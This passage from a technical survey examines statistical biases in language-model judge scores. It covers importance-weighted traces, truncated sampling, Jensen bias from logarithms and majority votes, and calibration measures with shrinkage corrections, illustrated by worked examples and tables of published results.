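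*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) reconstructs the derivation of Kong's 1992 formula and identifies several weaknesses. The formula leaves out bias, which can be significant in small samples. Its value never falls below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite. It also uses only the weights, not the verdicts, though the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another.

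### Why long traces produce extreme weights

A trace's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of one ratio per token. Small differences compound. Zhang, Ye and colleagues show that if the ratios are independent, the variance of the product is

(1 + χ₁²)(1 + χ₂²) … (1 + χ_T²) − 1,

where T is the number of tokens and χ_t² is the variance of the ratio at token t. Since the mean weight is one, ρ is the product without the final −1. If the ratios typically differ from one by 10 percent, each χ² is 0.01. For a trace of 500 tokens, ρ is then 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and a thousand traces are worth about seven. If they typically differ by 3 percent, χ² is about 0.001 and ρ is only 1.6.

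The logarithm of the weight is a sum over tokens, so its variance grows in proportion to length. With 500 tokens and per-token ratios that vary by 10 percent, that variance is about 5. If the logarithm is roughly normal, the median weight is about 0.08 even though the mean is 1. Most traces therefore contribute very little to the average, which depends on rare traces with very large weights that a small sample will usually miss.

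Real traces may be less extreme because many tokens are nearly certain. Yu and colleagues show that a given difference in log-odds between two systems moves the ratio far from one for an uncertain token but barely changes it for a confident one. The number of uncertain tokens in a trace therefore matters more than its length. Rare disagreements can still dominate, however. In a mixture-of-experts model after training, their error bound for exact token weights was more than twenty times the bound without weights.

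*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) gives an example of this concentration, though its weights are of a different kind. Domke had a language model write 1,024 statistical models for a polling problem and weighted each by how well it fitted the data. Of the 568 that ran, one received essentially all the weight. Domke also points out that some commercial providers do not disclose the probabilities of generated text. A developer cannot compute a judge's importance weights without the probabilities for the whole trace, including any hidden reasoning.

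Reusing old traces has harmed policy training. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using responses from versions up to ten updates old. Even with weights capped at 8, the effective sample size declined and then collapsed, and the reward and the accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply. Capping limits the variance but adds a bias that more samples do not remove. In the judge example, a cap of 2 halves the weight of careful traces, so the estimate approaches 0.75 instead of 0.60.

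### Traces that truncated sampling removes

Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches p. The software then rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens and sets the rest to zero. If the target judge uses the same truncation, the traces need no correction. If the target is the untruncated judge, any trace containing a discarded token has positive probability under the target but zero probability under the proposal.

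Reweighting cannot recover such a trace, because it never appears in the sample. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) notes that, for single tokens, reweighting is exact for the kept tokens but cannot restore what the removed ones would have contributed. The loss also builds up over a trace, so top-p sampling does not limit the lost share of whole texts to 1 − p (*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, 2026). If truncation discards an average of 1 percent of the probability at each of 300 tokens, the kept traces account for only about 5 percent of the full judge's probability. Many of the lost traces may differ from kept ones only in wording. If τ is the lost share, the estimate from the kept traces exceeds θ by τ times the kept traces' acceptance rate minus the lost traces' acceptance rate, with the subtraction done first.

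The bias is large when the discarded tokens lead to different verdicts. For example, suppose a judge checks a solution line by line for ten lines. At each line, its most probable next word has probability 0.96, and "Wait" has probability 0.04. If the judge writes "Wait", it finds an error and rejects the solution. If it never writes "Wait", it accepts 90 percent of the time. The probability that it never writes "Wait" is 0.96¹⁰ = 0.665, so θ is about 0.665 × 0.90 = 0.60. Top-p sampling at 0.95 removes "Wait" at every line, which raises the acceptance rate to 0.90.

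Normalizing the weights hides this loss. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026), a paper about training on automatically checkable answers, shows that the exact ratio for a kept token is the total probability of the kept set. In the example, every trace therefore has the same weight, 0.665. The weights remain equal after normalization, so the effective sample size equals K and the estimate stays near 0.90. Before normalization, the average weight reveals the loss because it estimates the share of the target's traces that the proposal can write. But vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns the probabilities from before truncation by default. A developer who uses them gets a ratio of exactly one for every token and sees no mismatch.

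*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives two remedies, again for policy training. One is to apply the sampler's truncation to the target as well. For a judge, this means accepting the truncated judge's θ as the quantity to estimate. The other is to turn truncation off during sampling.

### The plain importance estimator

A developer who knows the exact weights can skip the division by their sum. The plain estimator is the average of w × z over the K traces, and its expected value is θ at every sample size. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states that the proposal must be able to produce every text that has positive probability under the target and a nonzero value. For the "yes" probability, those texts are the accepted traces. In the "Wait" example, all the lost traces reject the solution, so the plain estimator averages 0.665 × 0.90, which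 is the correct 0.60. If the lost traces had accepted it, the estimate would have been too low by 0.335.

The plain estimator can give values outside the interval from 0 to 1. In the earlier example of a judge with careful and quick traces, the true probability of rejection is 0.4. Each careful trace adds a weight of 4, so a sample of eight traces with three careful ones gives an estimate of 12/8 = 1.5. About 4 percent of samples of eight traces contain at least three careful ones. Replacing values above 1 with 1 makes the estimator biased again and lowers the expected estimate to 0.378.

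Its accuracy also depends on which verdict it estimates. With eight traces, the root-mean-square error is 0.07 for the probability of acceptance and 0.42 for the probability of rejection, because the large weights all belong to rejections. The self-normalized estimates of the two verdicts always sum to one, so both have an error of 0.29.

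## How do logarithms, thresholds and majority votes bias an unbiased estimate?

Capping an importance estimate at 1 makes it biased even if it was unbiased before the cap. Further processing can also bias a plain count of verdicts. Let p be the probability that a valid verdict is a yes (for a fixed judge, p = θ), and let p̂ be the share of yeses among n independent valid verdicts. Then p̂ is an unbiased estimate of p. But many systems take the logarithm of p̂, convert it to log-odds, compare it with a threshold, or keep only the majority verdict. The average result then usually differs from the result of applying the same step to p itself.

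### Jensen's inequality

The logarithm bends downwards, so errors of equal size in p̂ have unequal effects. If p is 0.5, an estimate of 0.3 lowers the natural logarithm by 0.51, while an estimate of 0.7 raises it by only 0.34. The average logarithm is therefore too low even when the errors in p̂ average to zero. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of any function that bends downwards is at most its value at the average input, and the reverse holds for functions that bend upwards. Straight-line functions, such as doubling or subtracting a constant, cause no bias.

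The size of the bias follows from a Taylor series. For a smooth function f,

f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½f″(p)(p̂ − p)².

The middle term averages to zero, and the average of (p̂ − p)² is the variance of p̂, which is p(1 − p)/n. This gives

bias ≈ f″(p) p(1 − p)/(2n).

The formula is exact for quadratic functions. For example, two runs of a judge disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 at p = 0.8. A developer who substitutes p̂ from five verdicts for p gets 0.256 on average.

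For the logarithm, f″(p) = −1/p², so the bias is about −(1 − p)/(2np). For the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the bias is about (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The estimated log-odds therefore overstate how strongly a judge favors one verdict. With fifty verdicts at p = 0.9, the biases are about −0.001 for the logarithm and +0.09 for the log-odds.

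### When every verdict agrees

If no verdict is a yes, log p̂ is minus infinity, and the log-odds are infinite whenever the verdicts are unanimous. At p = 0.9, the verdicts are unanimous in 35 percent of samples of ten and 0.5 percent of samples of fifty. Any chance of an infinite value keeps the average from being finite, so the formulas above describe only samples without one.

The usual remedy is to add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary verdicts. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020), which studied the problem for simulated models of human behaviour, gives the estimate for a fixed number of draws n as log((m + 1)/(n + 1)), where m is the number of yeses. The imaginary yes keeps the estimate finite, but it raises the logarithm by about (1 − p)/(np). That is twice the size of the original bias, so the new bias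 is about as large as the old one, with the opposite sign. The table shows this for ten verdicts.

| p | log p | Chance of no yes | Formula for the plain logarithm's bias | Actual bias with one imaginary yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.1% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 35% | −0.45 | +0.49 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 90% | −4.95 | +2.28 |

In the last row, most samples contain no yes, so the estimate is usually log(1/11), or −2.40, and would be about the same if p were a thousand times smaller. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing a hundred bets in a row on a slot machine. The player learns that the win rate is probably below 1 percent, but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.01 percent. The difference between those rates hardly affects the expected winnings but changes the logarithm a great deal, and pseudo-counts substitute an assumption for the missing information.

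For log-odds, the standard correction adds half a yes and half a no. *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) notes that this reduces the bias to order 1/n². With ten verdicts at p = 0.9, the bias is −0.14, while the formula gives +0.44 without the correction. At p = 0.99 it is −1.67, because even ten yeses out of ten give only log 21, or 3.04, while the true log-odds are 4.60. The corrected estimate also depends on how the developer groups the verdicts. Ten yeses in one batch give odds of 10.5 to 0.5, or 21 to 1. If the software corrects two batches of five separately and then adds the counts, the odds are 11 to 1. Kosmidis also points out that no single constant works best for every regression model, which matters to anyone who fits a model to judge verdicts rather than scoring one response.

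### Majority votes and other thresholds

A majority vote returns 1 if more than half of the verdicts are yes and 0 otherwise. With five verdicts, the chance of a 1 is

g(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This turns p = 0.6 into 0.683 and p = 0.4 into 0.317. It leaves 0.5 unchanged and moves 0.9 to 0.991.

Whether a majority vote is biased depends on what the developer wants to estimate. At p = 0.6, a vote of five verdicts is on average 0.083 too high as an estimate of p. If the developer instead wants the judge's more likely verdict, the target is 1 and the vote is on average 0.317 too low. Using 21 verdicts only reduces this second gap to 0.174. The Taylor formula does not apply here because a threshold is a jump, not a smooth curve. As n grows, the gap eventually shrinks very fast if p is away from one half, but if p is exactly one half, the vote is equally likely to go either way at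 any odd n.

Other cut-offs behave similarly. Suppose a filter keeps a response if at least 80 percent of its verdicts are yes. A response with p = 0.75 should fail, but it passes 63 percent of the time with five verdicts and about 15 percent with a hundred.

Majority voting is useful when a system needs one decision and the judge is right more often than wrong on the item. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time on an item, a majority of five votes will be right 94 percent of the time. Voting makes errors more likely when the judge is usually wrong. If a judge accepts a wrong answer 70 percent of the time, a majority of five will accept it 84 percent of the time. GPT-4's overall rate of accepting wrong answers in the MT-Bench mathematics trials was 70 percent.

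Votes from several different judges can correct some of these errors, but less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing these judges with open-weight ones gave the most accurate majority votes of the combinations tested.

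Voting also discards the margin, since three yeses out of five and five out of five give the same score. This makes rankings less accurate. If two responses with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 are each judged five times and ties are broken at random, the share of yeses ranks them correctly 73 percent of the time and the majority vote 68 percent. The vote is also a much noisier reward, with a variance of 0.217 at p = 0.6, against 0.048 for the share. It removes nearly all the difference between strong responses, since the expected vote is 0.991 at p = 0.90 and 0.99999 at p = 0.99.

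Wang and colleagues found a similar loss in practice. They compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its mode, the most probable score, which a majority vote approaches as the number of samples grows. The mean did better whether the judge scored answers one at a time, in pairs or in lists. The gap was smaller when the judge reasoned first, because its final token distribution was then usually narrow.

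### Why no correction removes the bias completely

A better pseudo-count can reduce the bias of a logarithm, but no rule based on a fixed number of yes-or-no verdicts can remove it for every p. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, give a short proof of this classical result, which they credit to Halmos in 1946. Since the order of independent verdicts carries no information about p, an estimator only has to assign a number t_j to each possible count j of yeses. Its expected value is then

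t₀(1 − p)ⁿ + t₁np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + t_n pⁿ.

Whatever numbers the developer chooses, this is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. It cannot equal the logarithm for every p, because the logarithm falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, while every polynomial stays finite. It cannot equal the log-odds for the same reason, and it cannot equal an exact threshold because a polynomial cannot jump.

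Conversely, every polynomial in p of degree at most n has an unbiased estimator from n verdicts. *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives the formula for powers of p. With m yeses, the estimate of p² is m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)), the share of pairs of verdicts in which both are yes. Similarly, the share of pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate 2p(1 − p). The five-vote function g(p) is a polynomial of degree five, so five verdicts are enough to estimate it without bias.

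Letting the number of verdicts depend on earlier ones does not allow an unbiased estimate of log p if that number has a maximum. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016) shows that the expected value of any estimate from such a plan is still a polynomial in p, and log p is not a polynomial. Sampling until the first yes has no maximum, and it does allow an unbiased estimate of log p.

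With a fixed budget, a developer can instead choose a polynomial close to the logarithm. The logarithm equals an infinite series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ten verdicts allow an unbiased estimate of the first ten terms of the Taylor series for log p around p = 1. At p = 0.1 these terms add up to −2.12, while log p is −2.30, so the remaining bias is +0.18. Adding an imaginary yes to the ten verdicts before taking the log gives a bias of +0.49.

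*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this series to train models on problems with automatically checkable answers, so no judge is involved. Here p is the chance that the policy solves a problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises p. Raising log p instead gives each problem an extra weight of 1/p, which favours hard problems. The method draws N attempts and averages the update over the successful ones, making no update if all fail. On average, this gives the weight (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which matches the series cut off after N terms. For a problem with p = 0.01, the weight is 27.5 with 32 attempts, far below the 100 that log p requires. Extra attempts therefore change the objective as well as reducing the noise. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) proves a general limit on such updates. If an update averages over successes and multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on their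 number, its expected weight is a polynomial in p of degree at most N − 1.

### Logarithms of a reference answer's probability

Other training methods also take the logarithm of a probability averaged over reasoning traces, and the logarithm has the same effect there as it would on a judge's averaged token scores. In these methods, the policy writes a trace, and the reward is based on the probability that the policy then gives to a reference answer from the dataset. Unlike a judge, the policy gives no verdict on a response, and it changes during training.

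Suppose a policy writes two kinds of trace equally often, and the reference answer has probability 0.9 after one kind and 0.1 after the other. The overall probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two separate logarithms is −1.20. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present JEPO, a method that trains on this lower value, which they call Jensen's lower bound. They also use a tighter version that averages the probabilities of n traces before taking the logarithm. In the example, its expected value is −0.95 with two traces and −0.80 with four. The gap from the logarithm of the overall probability disappears only if every trace gives the reference answer the same probability. Averaging the logarithms of a judge's token scores over traces would likewise penalize a response on which the traces disagree, even if its overall "yes" probability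 were no lower.

Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, JEPO with four traces performed better than with one, and on held-out problems it did about as well as training with an automatic answer checker. When they varied the number of traces, n, from 1 to 8, more traces gave higher training performance for a given amount of change in the model. This fits the theory, although a larger n also changes the noise of the updates.

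Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared probability and log-probability rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of math problems with short answers and two with long answers. For the short-answer sets, the table gives the percentage of problems the trained model solves. The figure before the slash is for always taking the most probable token, and the figure after it is for sampling at temperature 1. Each figure averages two runs with 32 traces per problem during training.

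| Model and data | Right-or-wrong reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

Compared with the probability reward, the log-probability reward made little difference to the most probable answer but lowered accuracy under sampling by 7 to 11 points. Raising the reference answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to a probability reward but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. The logarithm thus discourages confident errors, and the paper suggests that it leads the model to spread its probability over more answers.

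In the same experiments, Jensen bias reversed a comparison between two models. A Qwen model trained on DeepScaleR, with the average probability of the reference answer's tokens as its reward, had an average log-probability of −0.85 when measured with one trace per problem. It looked worse than a model fine-tuned to answer without a trace, whose score of −0.76 has no such bias. With 32 traces per problem, the first model's score rose to −0.59, above the fine-tuned model's.

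For long answers, the probability of reproducing the whole reference text is close to zero, so models trained with a probability reward learned almost nothing on mathematical proofs. Log-probability rewards matched ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, but Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to about 9. Because so little reasoning was left to vary, measurements with one trace and with 32 agreed to four decimal places. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong advantage for JEPO over the simple log-probability reward, while Tang and colleagues found that, on proofs, JEPO eventually did better than fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long and with larger batches, so the two results may be compatible.

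## Why can a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated after sampling?

A score based on a few verdicts can mislead readers even if nobody takes a logarithm or a majority vote. For each response, the share of yes verdicts, p̂, equals the verdict probability p on average. But someone who sees a score of 1.00 usually wants to know how many of the responses with that score are correct. With only a few verdicts per response, some of those responses will be incorrect, even if the judge's own probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

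### Measures of calibration

A classifier that labels ten items with a confidence of 0.7 each and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated on those items (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*). Similarly, a judge is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the responses it accepts with probability p is correct. In some tests, "correct" means that people preferred the response.

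A reliability diagram shows this. The tester sorts the scored responses into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of correct responses in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, while an overconfident judge's points fall below it at high scores and above it at low scores.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the vertical distances from the diagonal. With M tested responses, of which M_b fall in bin b,

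ECE = sum over bins of (M_b/M) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|.

Many studies use the confidence in the chosen verdict instead of the probability of a yes, and compare it with how often the verdict is right.

The Brier score is the average of (score − y)², where y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. A score of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the response is correct and 0.81 if it is not. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also measures how well a judge distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. If half of all responses are correct, a judge that gives every response 0.5 has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25.

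A standard decomposition, due to Murphy, separates the two qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the share of correct responses at that score, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of correct responses varies across scores, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct responses.

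### Why extreme scores are partly luck

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts on a response and all four are yes. The response may have p = 0.95, but a response with p = 0.7 also gets four yeses 24 percent of the time. Some responses therefore get perfect scores partly by chance, and the average p of all responses with perfect scores is below 1. For the same reason, students with the highest marks on one exam tend to do slightly worse on the next.

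The size of the effect depends on how p varies across responses. Statisticians often describe this with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that the values of p are closer together. If n independent verdicts include k yeses, Bayes' theorem gives the average p of all responses with that count:

E[p | k] = (a + k)/(a + b + n).

This is the Beta–Binomial model. When a = b = 1, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The next table shows this case for a perfectly calibrated judge that gives four verdicts per response. Each count of yeses, from 0 to 4, is then equally common.

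| Yeses out of four | Estimate p̂ | Average p, which is also the share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.167 |

This judge's measured ECE is the average gap, 0.10, although its exact probabilities would have an ECE of zero. For an even number of verdicts n, the error in this example is 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.045 with ten verdicts and 0.024 with twenty. With a single verdict, the error is 0.333.

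The judge also looks overconfident on average. If a developer keeps the majority verdict and reports its share of the samples as the confidence, the average confidence is 80 percent, but only 70 percent of the verdicts are right (with ties broken at random). With the exact probabilities, both figures would be 75 percent.

Weather forecasters have the same problem. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and report the share of runs that predict rain. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, bring together earlier results on how the number of runs affects the score. With n independent runs, or verdicts, the expected Brier score exceeds the score of the exact p by

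E[p(1 − p)]/n.

The error p̂ − y is the sum of the sampling error p̂ − p and the judge's own error p − y. For a given p, the sampling error averages zero and is unrelated to whether the response is correct, so the mean squares of the two errors add. In the example, E[p(1 − p)] is 1/6, and sampling raises the Brier score by 0.042, from 0.167 to 0.208. For a perfectly calibrated judge, sampling n verdicts always raises the score by 1/n of its original value, however p is distributed. With four verdicts, the increase is 25 percent.

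Ferro and colleagues also give a version for verdicts that are not independent. It replaces p(1 − p) with half the probability that two verdicts on the same response disagree. Repeated draws of the final token after one trace mostly agree, so they barely improve the score.

### Shrinking the estimate

The formula for E[p | k] also provides the repair. Primo, Ferro and colleagues (2009), in *Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts of Binary Events*, write it as a weighted average:

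corrected score = w × p̂ + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(a + b + n).

This shrinks each estimate towards the average p of all responses. In the example, w is two thirds, so a score of 1.00 becomes 0.833, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.667, and the ECE falls to zero.

The Brier score improves less, from 0.208 to 0.194, which removes only a third of the increase caused by sampling. The rest of the increase is lost resolution, because responses with quite different p often get the same count from four verdicts, and rescaling the scores cannot separate them.

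The corrected score is calibrated, but it is a biased estimate of p. For a response with p = 0.9, the raw share averages 0.90 over repeated samples, while the corrected score averages 0.767. The corrected score is better for reporting confidence in a single response. For a model's average on a benchmark, the raw shares are better, because shrinking towards a pool that includes weaker models would lower a strong model's average.

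To choose w, a developer needs the mean and spread of p across responses. Both can be estimated from the verdicts alone, without knowing which responses are correct, because

Var(p̂) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n.

The last term is the sampling noise. The developer can estimate it from how often verdicts on the same response disagree, which requires at least two verdicts per response. In the example, the variance of the scores is 0.125, of which 0.042 is noise. The remaining 0.083 is two thirds of the total, and this fraction is w.

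The right amount of shrinkage differs greatly between judges. The next table compares three perfectly calibrated judges that each give four verdicts.

| Distribution of p across responses | Average p after four yeses | ECE of the raw share | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near 0 or 1 (a = b = 0.2) | 0.955 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 0.833 | 0.100 | 0.042 |
| Mostly near one half (a = b = 5) | 0.643 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

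A judge that is nearly always certain therefore needs little correction, and the uniform correction would lower its perfect scores too far, to 0.833 instead of 0.955. The distribution also depends on which responses the judge sees, so a correction based on one set of responses may not suit another, and it can go out of date as a policy improves during training.

If every response has the same number of verdicts, shrinking leaves their ranking unchanged. If some have fewer, for instance because some calls failed, the ranking can change. In the uniform case, 19 yeses out of 20 rank below four out of four before shrinking but above it afterwards, with corrected scores of 0.909 and 0.833. Shrinking also makes the scores less spread out than the true probabilities. In the example, the variance is 0.083 for p and 0.056 for the corrected scores. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles,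 Not Points*, note that pulling predictions towards the mean can reduce the average error while misrepresenting how widely human ratings vary.

### Separating sampling noise from real overconfidence

Shrinking towards the average cannot fix a judge that accepts too many responses overall. Primo and colleagues found this problem in forecasts of wet winter days in Reading, England, made three days ahead with 50 runs per forecast. In the four winters used for fitting, 81 percent of the runs predicted a wet day, but only 54 percent of days were wet. In the next five winters, using the raw share of wet runs as the forecast gave a Brier score of 0.308, worse than the 0.252 from always forecasting the average frequency of wet days.

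Sampling noise explains very little of this error. With 50 independent runs, it can add at most 0.25/50 = 0.005 to the Brier score, while the reliability term was 0.131. Shrinking the forecasts lowered the Brier score to 0.240. It lowered the high forecasts but raised the lowest ones, even though the model was predicting too much rain. Logistic regression, which fits a curve from forecasts to outcomes, didn't have to raise the low forecasts and reached 0.209. A developer needs human labels or known answers to fit such a curve for a judge.

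Taking more samples also separates the two kinds of error, because only sampling noise shrinks. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that answer questions about medical images. These models are not judges, but the study measured confidence similarly, as the share of 20 samples that gave the most common answer. All eight were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. By comparison, 20 samples would produce an error of only 2.4 points in the uniform example.

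To study smaller samples, Byun and colleagues took the shares from 100 samples, or 20 for the largest models, and treated them as exact. They simulated 1,000 draws at each smaller sample size. The calibration error fell as the sample size grew and changed little after 10 to 20 samples, which shows that the remaining error comes from the models rather than from sampling. The simulation assumes independent samples and keeps each model's answer fixed, so it omits the extra overconfidence that arises when a small sample also determines which answer is most common.

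A developer can also remove the expected effect of sampling from a measured Brier score. The correction in Ferro and colleagues subtracts the average of p̂(1 − p̂), divided by n − 1. In the uniform example this is 0.125/3, or 0.042, which brings the score back to 0.167. The correction makes it fair to compare a judge sampled four times with one sampled twenty times. It needs at least two verdicts per response, because one verdict gives no information about disagreement.

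Testing too few responses can also make a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated. Even if the scores are exact, the share of correct responses in a bin varies by chance, and every deviation adds to the ECE. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated perfectly calibrated confidences and found that the 95th percentile of the measured ECE was about 0.05 with 681 items and 0.20 with 25. An ECE of 0.15 on 25 items is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

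A larger test set reduces the error from having few test responses, but not the error from having few verdicts per response. Suppose a calibrated judge accepts each response with probability 0.7 and gives four verdicts on each. By a formula in Ferro and colleagues, having only four verdicts adds 0.0525 to the expected reliability term, and having only 100 test responses adds about 0.010. With 10,000 test responses, the error from the test set falls to 0.0001, but the error from the verdicts stays at 0.0525.

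### Measured calibration of judges

Wang and colleagues found that the mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. Using the mean also reduced the squared error, which is the Brier score when labels are 0 or 1. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without reasoning, this error fell from 0.145 to 0.097 on MT-Bench and from 0.118 to 0.102 on RewardBench, another set of human preferences.

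When GPT-4o compared two answers directly, reasoning before judging narrowed the distribution even more, reducing the average standard deviation on RewardBench from 0.065 to 0.002. Judges that scored answers did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases when the mean was used as the score. But reasoning usually helped in direct comparisons, so a narrower distribution does not always mean worse judgments.

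The study used one trace per judgment, so its distributions leave out the uncertainty about which trace a judge would sample. Once a sampled trace determines the verdict, the token probability is little better than a single verdict, which has an ECE of 0.333 in the uniform example.

Radharapu and colleagues compared vote shares from ten samples with a probe that predicts from a judge's activations whether its verdict is right. They trained the probe on 4,000 labelled judgments, with the Brier score as the loss. The table shows the ECE of three of the judges on new items of the same kind, each with one correct response, and on RewardBench, which was not in the probes' training data.

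| Judge | Vote share, correctness items | Probe, correctness items | Vote share, RewardBench | Probe, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.154 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes were much better on the first set and worse on RewardBench, where the judges were right more often and the probes underestimated their accuracy. A probe also needs labels and access to the model's activations, and it predicts whether the verdict is right rather than how often the judge would repeat it.

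Sampling noise cannot explain most of the vote-share errors. In the uniform example, ten votes would give an ECE of about 0.045, far below the 0.202 for Llama 70B. Sampling noise also makes a calibrated judge look overconfident, but the Qwen judge's vote shares were underconfident on JudgeBench, a harder set. When Radharapu and colleagues increased the number of samples, up to 30, the judges tended to become more overconfident, though they should have become less so if noise were the main cause.

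Some judges released in 2026, called typed decision models, take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option in one pass, without writing any text. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked eight of these models to choose the better of two answers on two sets of questions. The first set had 439 general questions with labels from preference datasets. The second had 533 questions with definite answers, where both responses were correct but one was clearer.

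| Judge | Accuracy, general | ECE, general | Accuracy, factual | ECE, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 78% | 0.08 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Kev 4B | 65% | 0.10 | 99% | 0.20 |
| Tev1 4B | 66% | 0.09 | 99% | 0.10 |
| Solar Decide | 67% | 0.25 | 96% | 0.03 |
| D1 | 75% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.08 |
| Perplexity Decider | 75% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.05 |
| Clef | 75% | 0.18 | 99% | 0.02 |
| Clef Flash | 65% | 0.21 | 92% | 0.07 |

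For most of these models, the errors cannot come from sampling. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated a prompt, the median model's probability moved by only 0.003, though Solar Decide's moved by about 0.10. On the general questions, Solar Decide was 90 percent sure on average and right 67 percent of the time. Some of the measured overconfidence may come from the labels, since some rejected answers in the preference datasets may be as good as the chosen ones.

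Good calibration on one kind of question did not carry over to the other. Solar Decide had the highest calibration error on general questions and one of the lowest on factual ones. Kev was right on 99 percent of the factual questions, but its confidence was much too low. Judges with low calibration error could also still be swayed by irrelevant cues. Perplexity Decider had one of the lowest calibration errors on general questions, but 26 percent more of its verdicts changed when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer than when the original prompt was repeated.

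Overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can also cancel out when a single ECE is computed over all items. Khan and Misri tested Laya, another typed decision model, on 1,065 synthetic items labeled by a language model. The items were tasks such as sorting support tickets and did not involve judging responses. On questions with eleven or more options, Laya's average confidence was 94.7 percent and its accuracy was 72.2 percent. On questions with three to five options, it was slightly underconfident, with average confidence of 63.3 percent and accuracy of 68.7 percent. The ECE for all items together was 0.073, but the average ECE across the four groups of questions was 0.143. The smallest groups had too few items to show whether Laya was miscalibrated on them.

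Adjusting all the confidences with one setting raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate setting for each group lowered the average ECE across groups to 0.073. Lane describes a modified reliability diagram for finding such groups. It splits each bin into two kinds of input, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible. A developer could use it to check whether a judge is, for example, overconfident about long responses and underconfident about short ones.

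## What happens when sampled scores are corrected with human labels?

Human labels can reveal a judge's own errors, while more verdicts from the same judge only bring the estimate closer to the judge's verdict probability. Many developers therefore have people label a small part of a test set, estimate the judge's errors from those labels, and correct the average score on the rest. The best-known correction divides one estimate by another, so it has the usual problems of a ratio estimator, which become severe when the judge is poor.

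### Sensitivity and specificity

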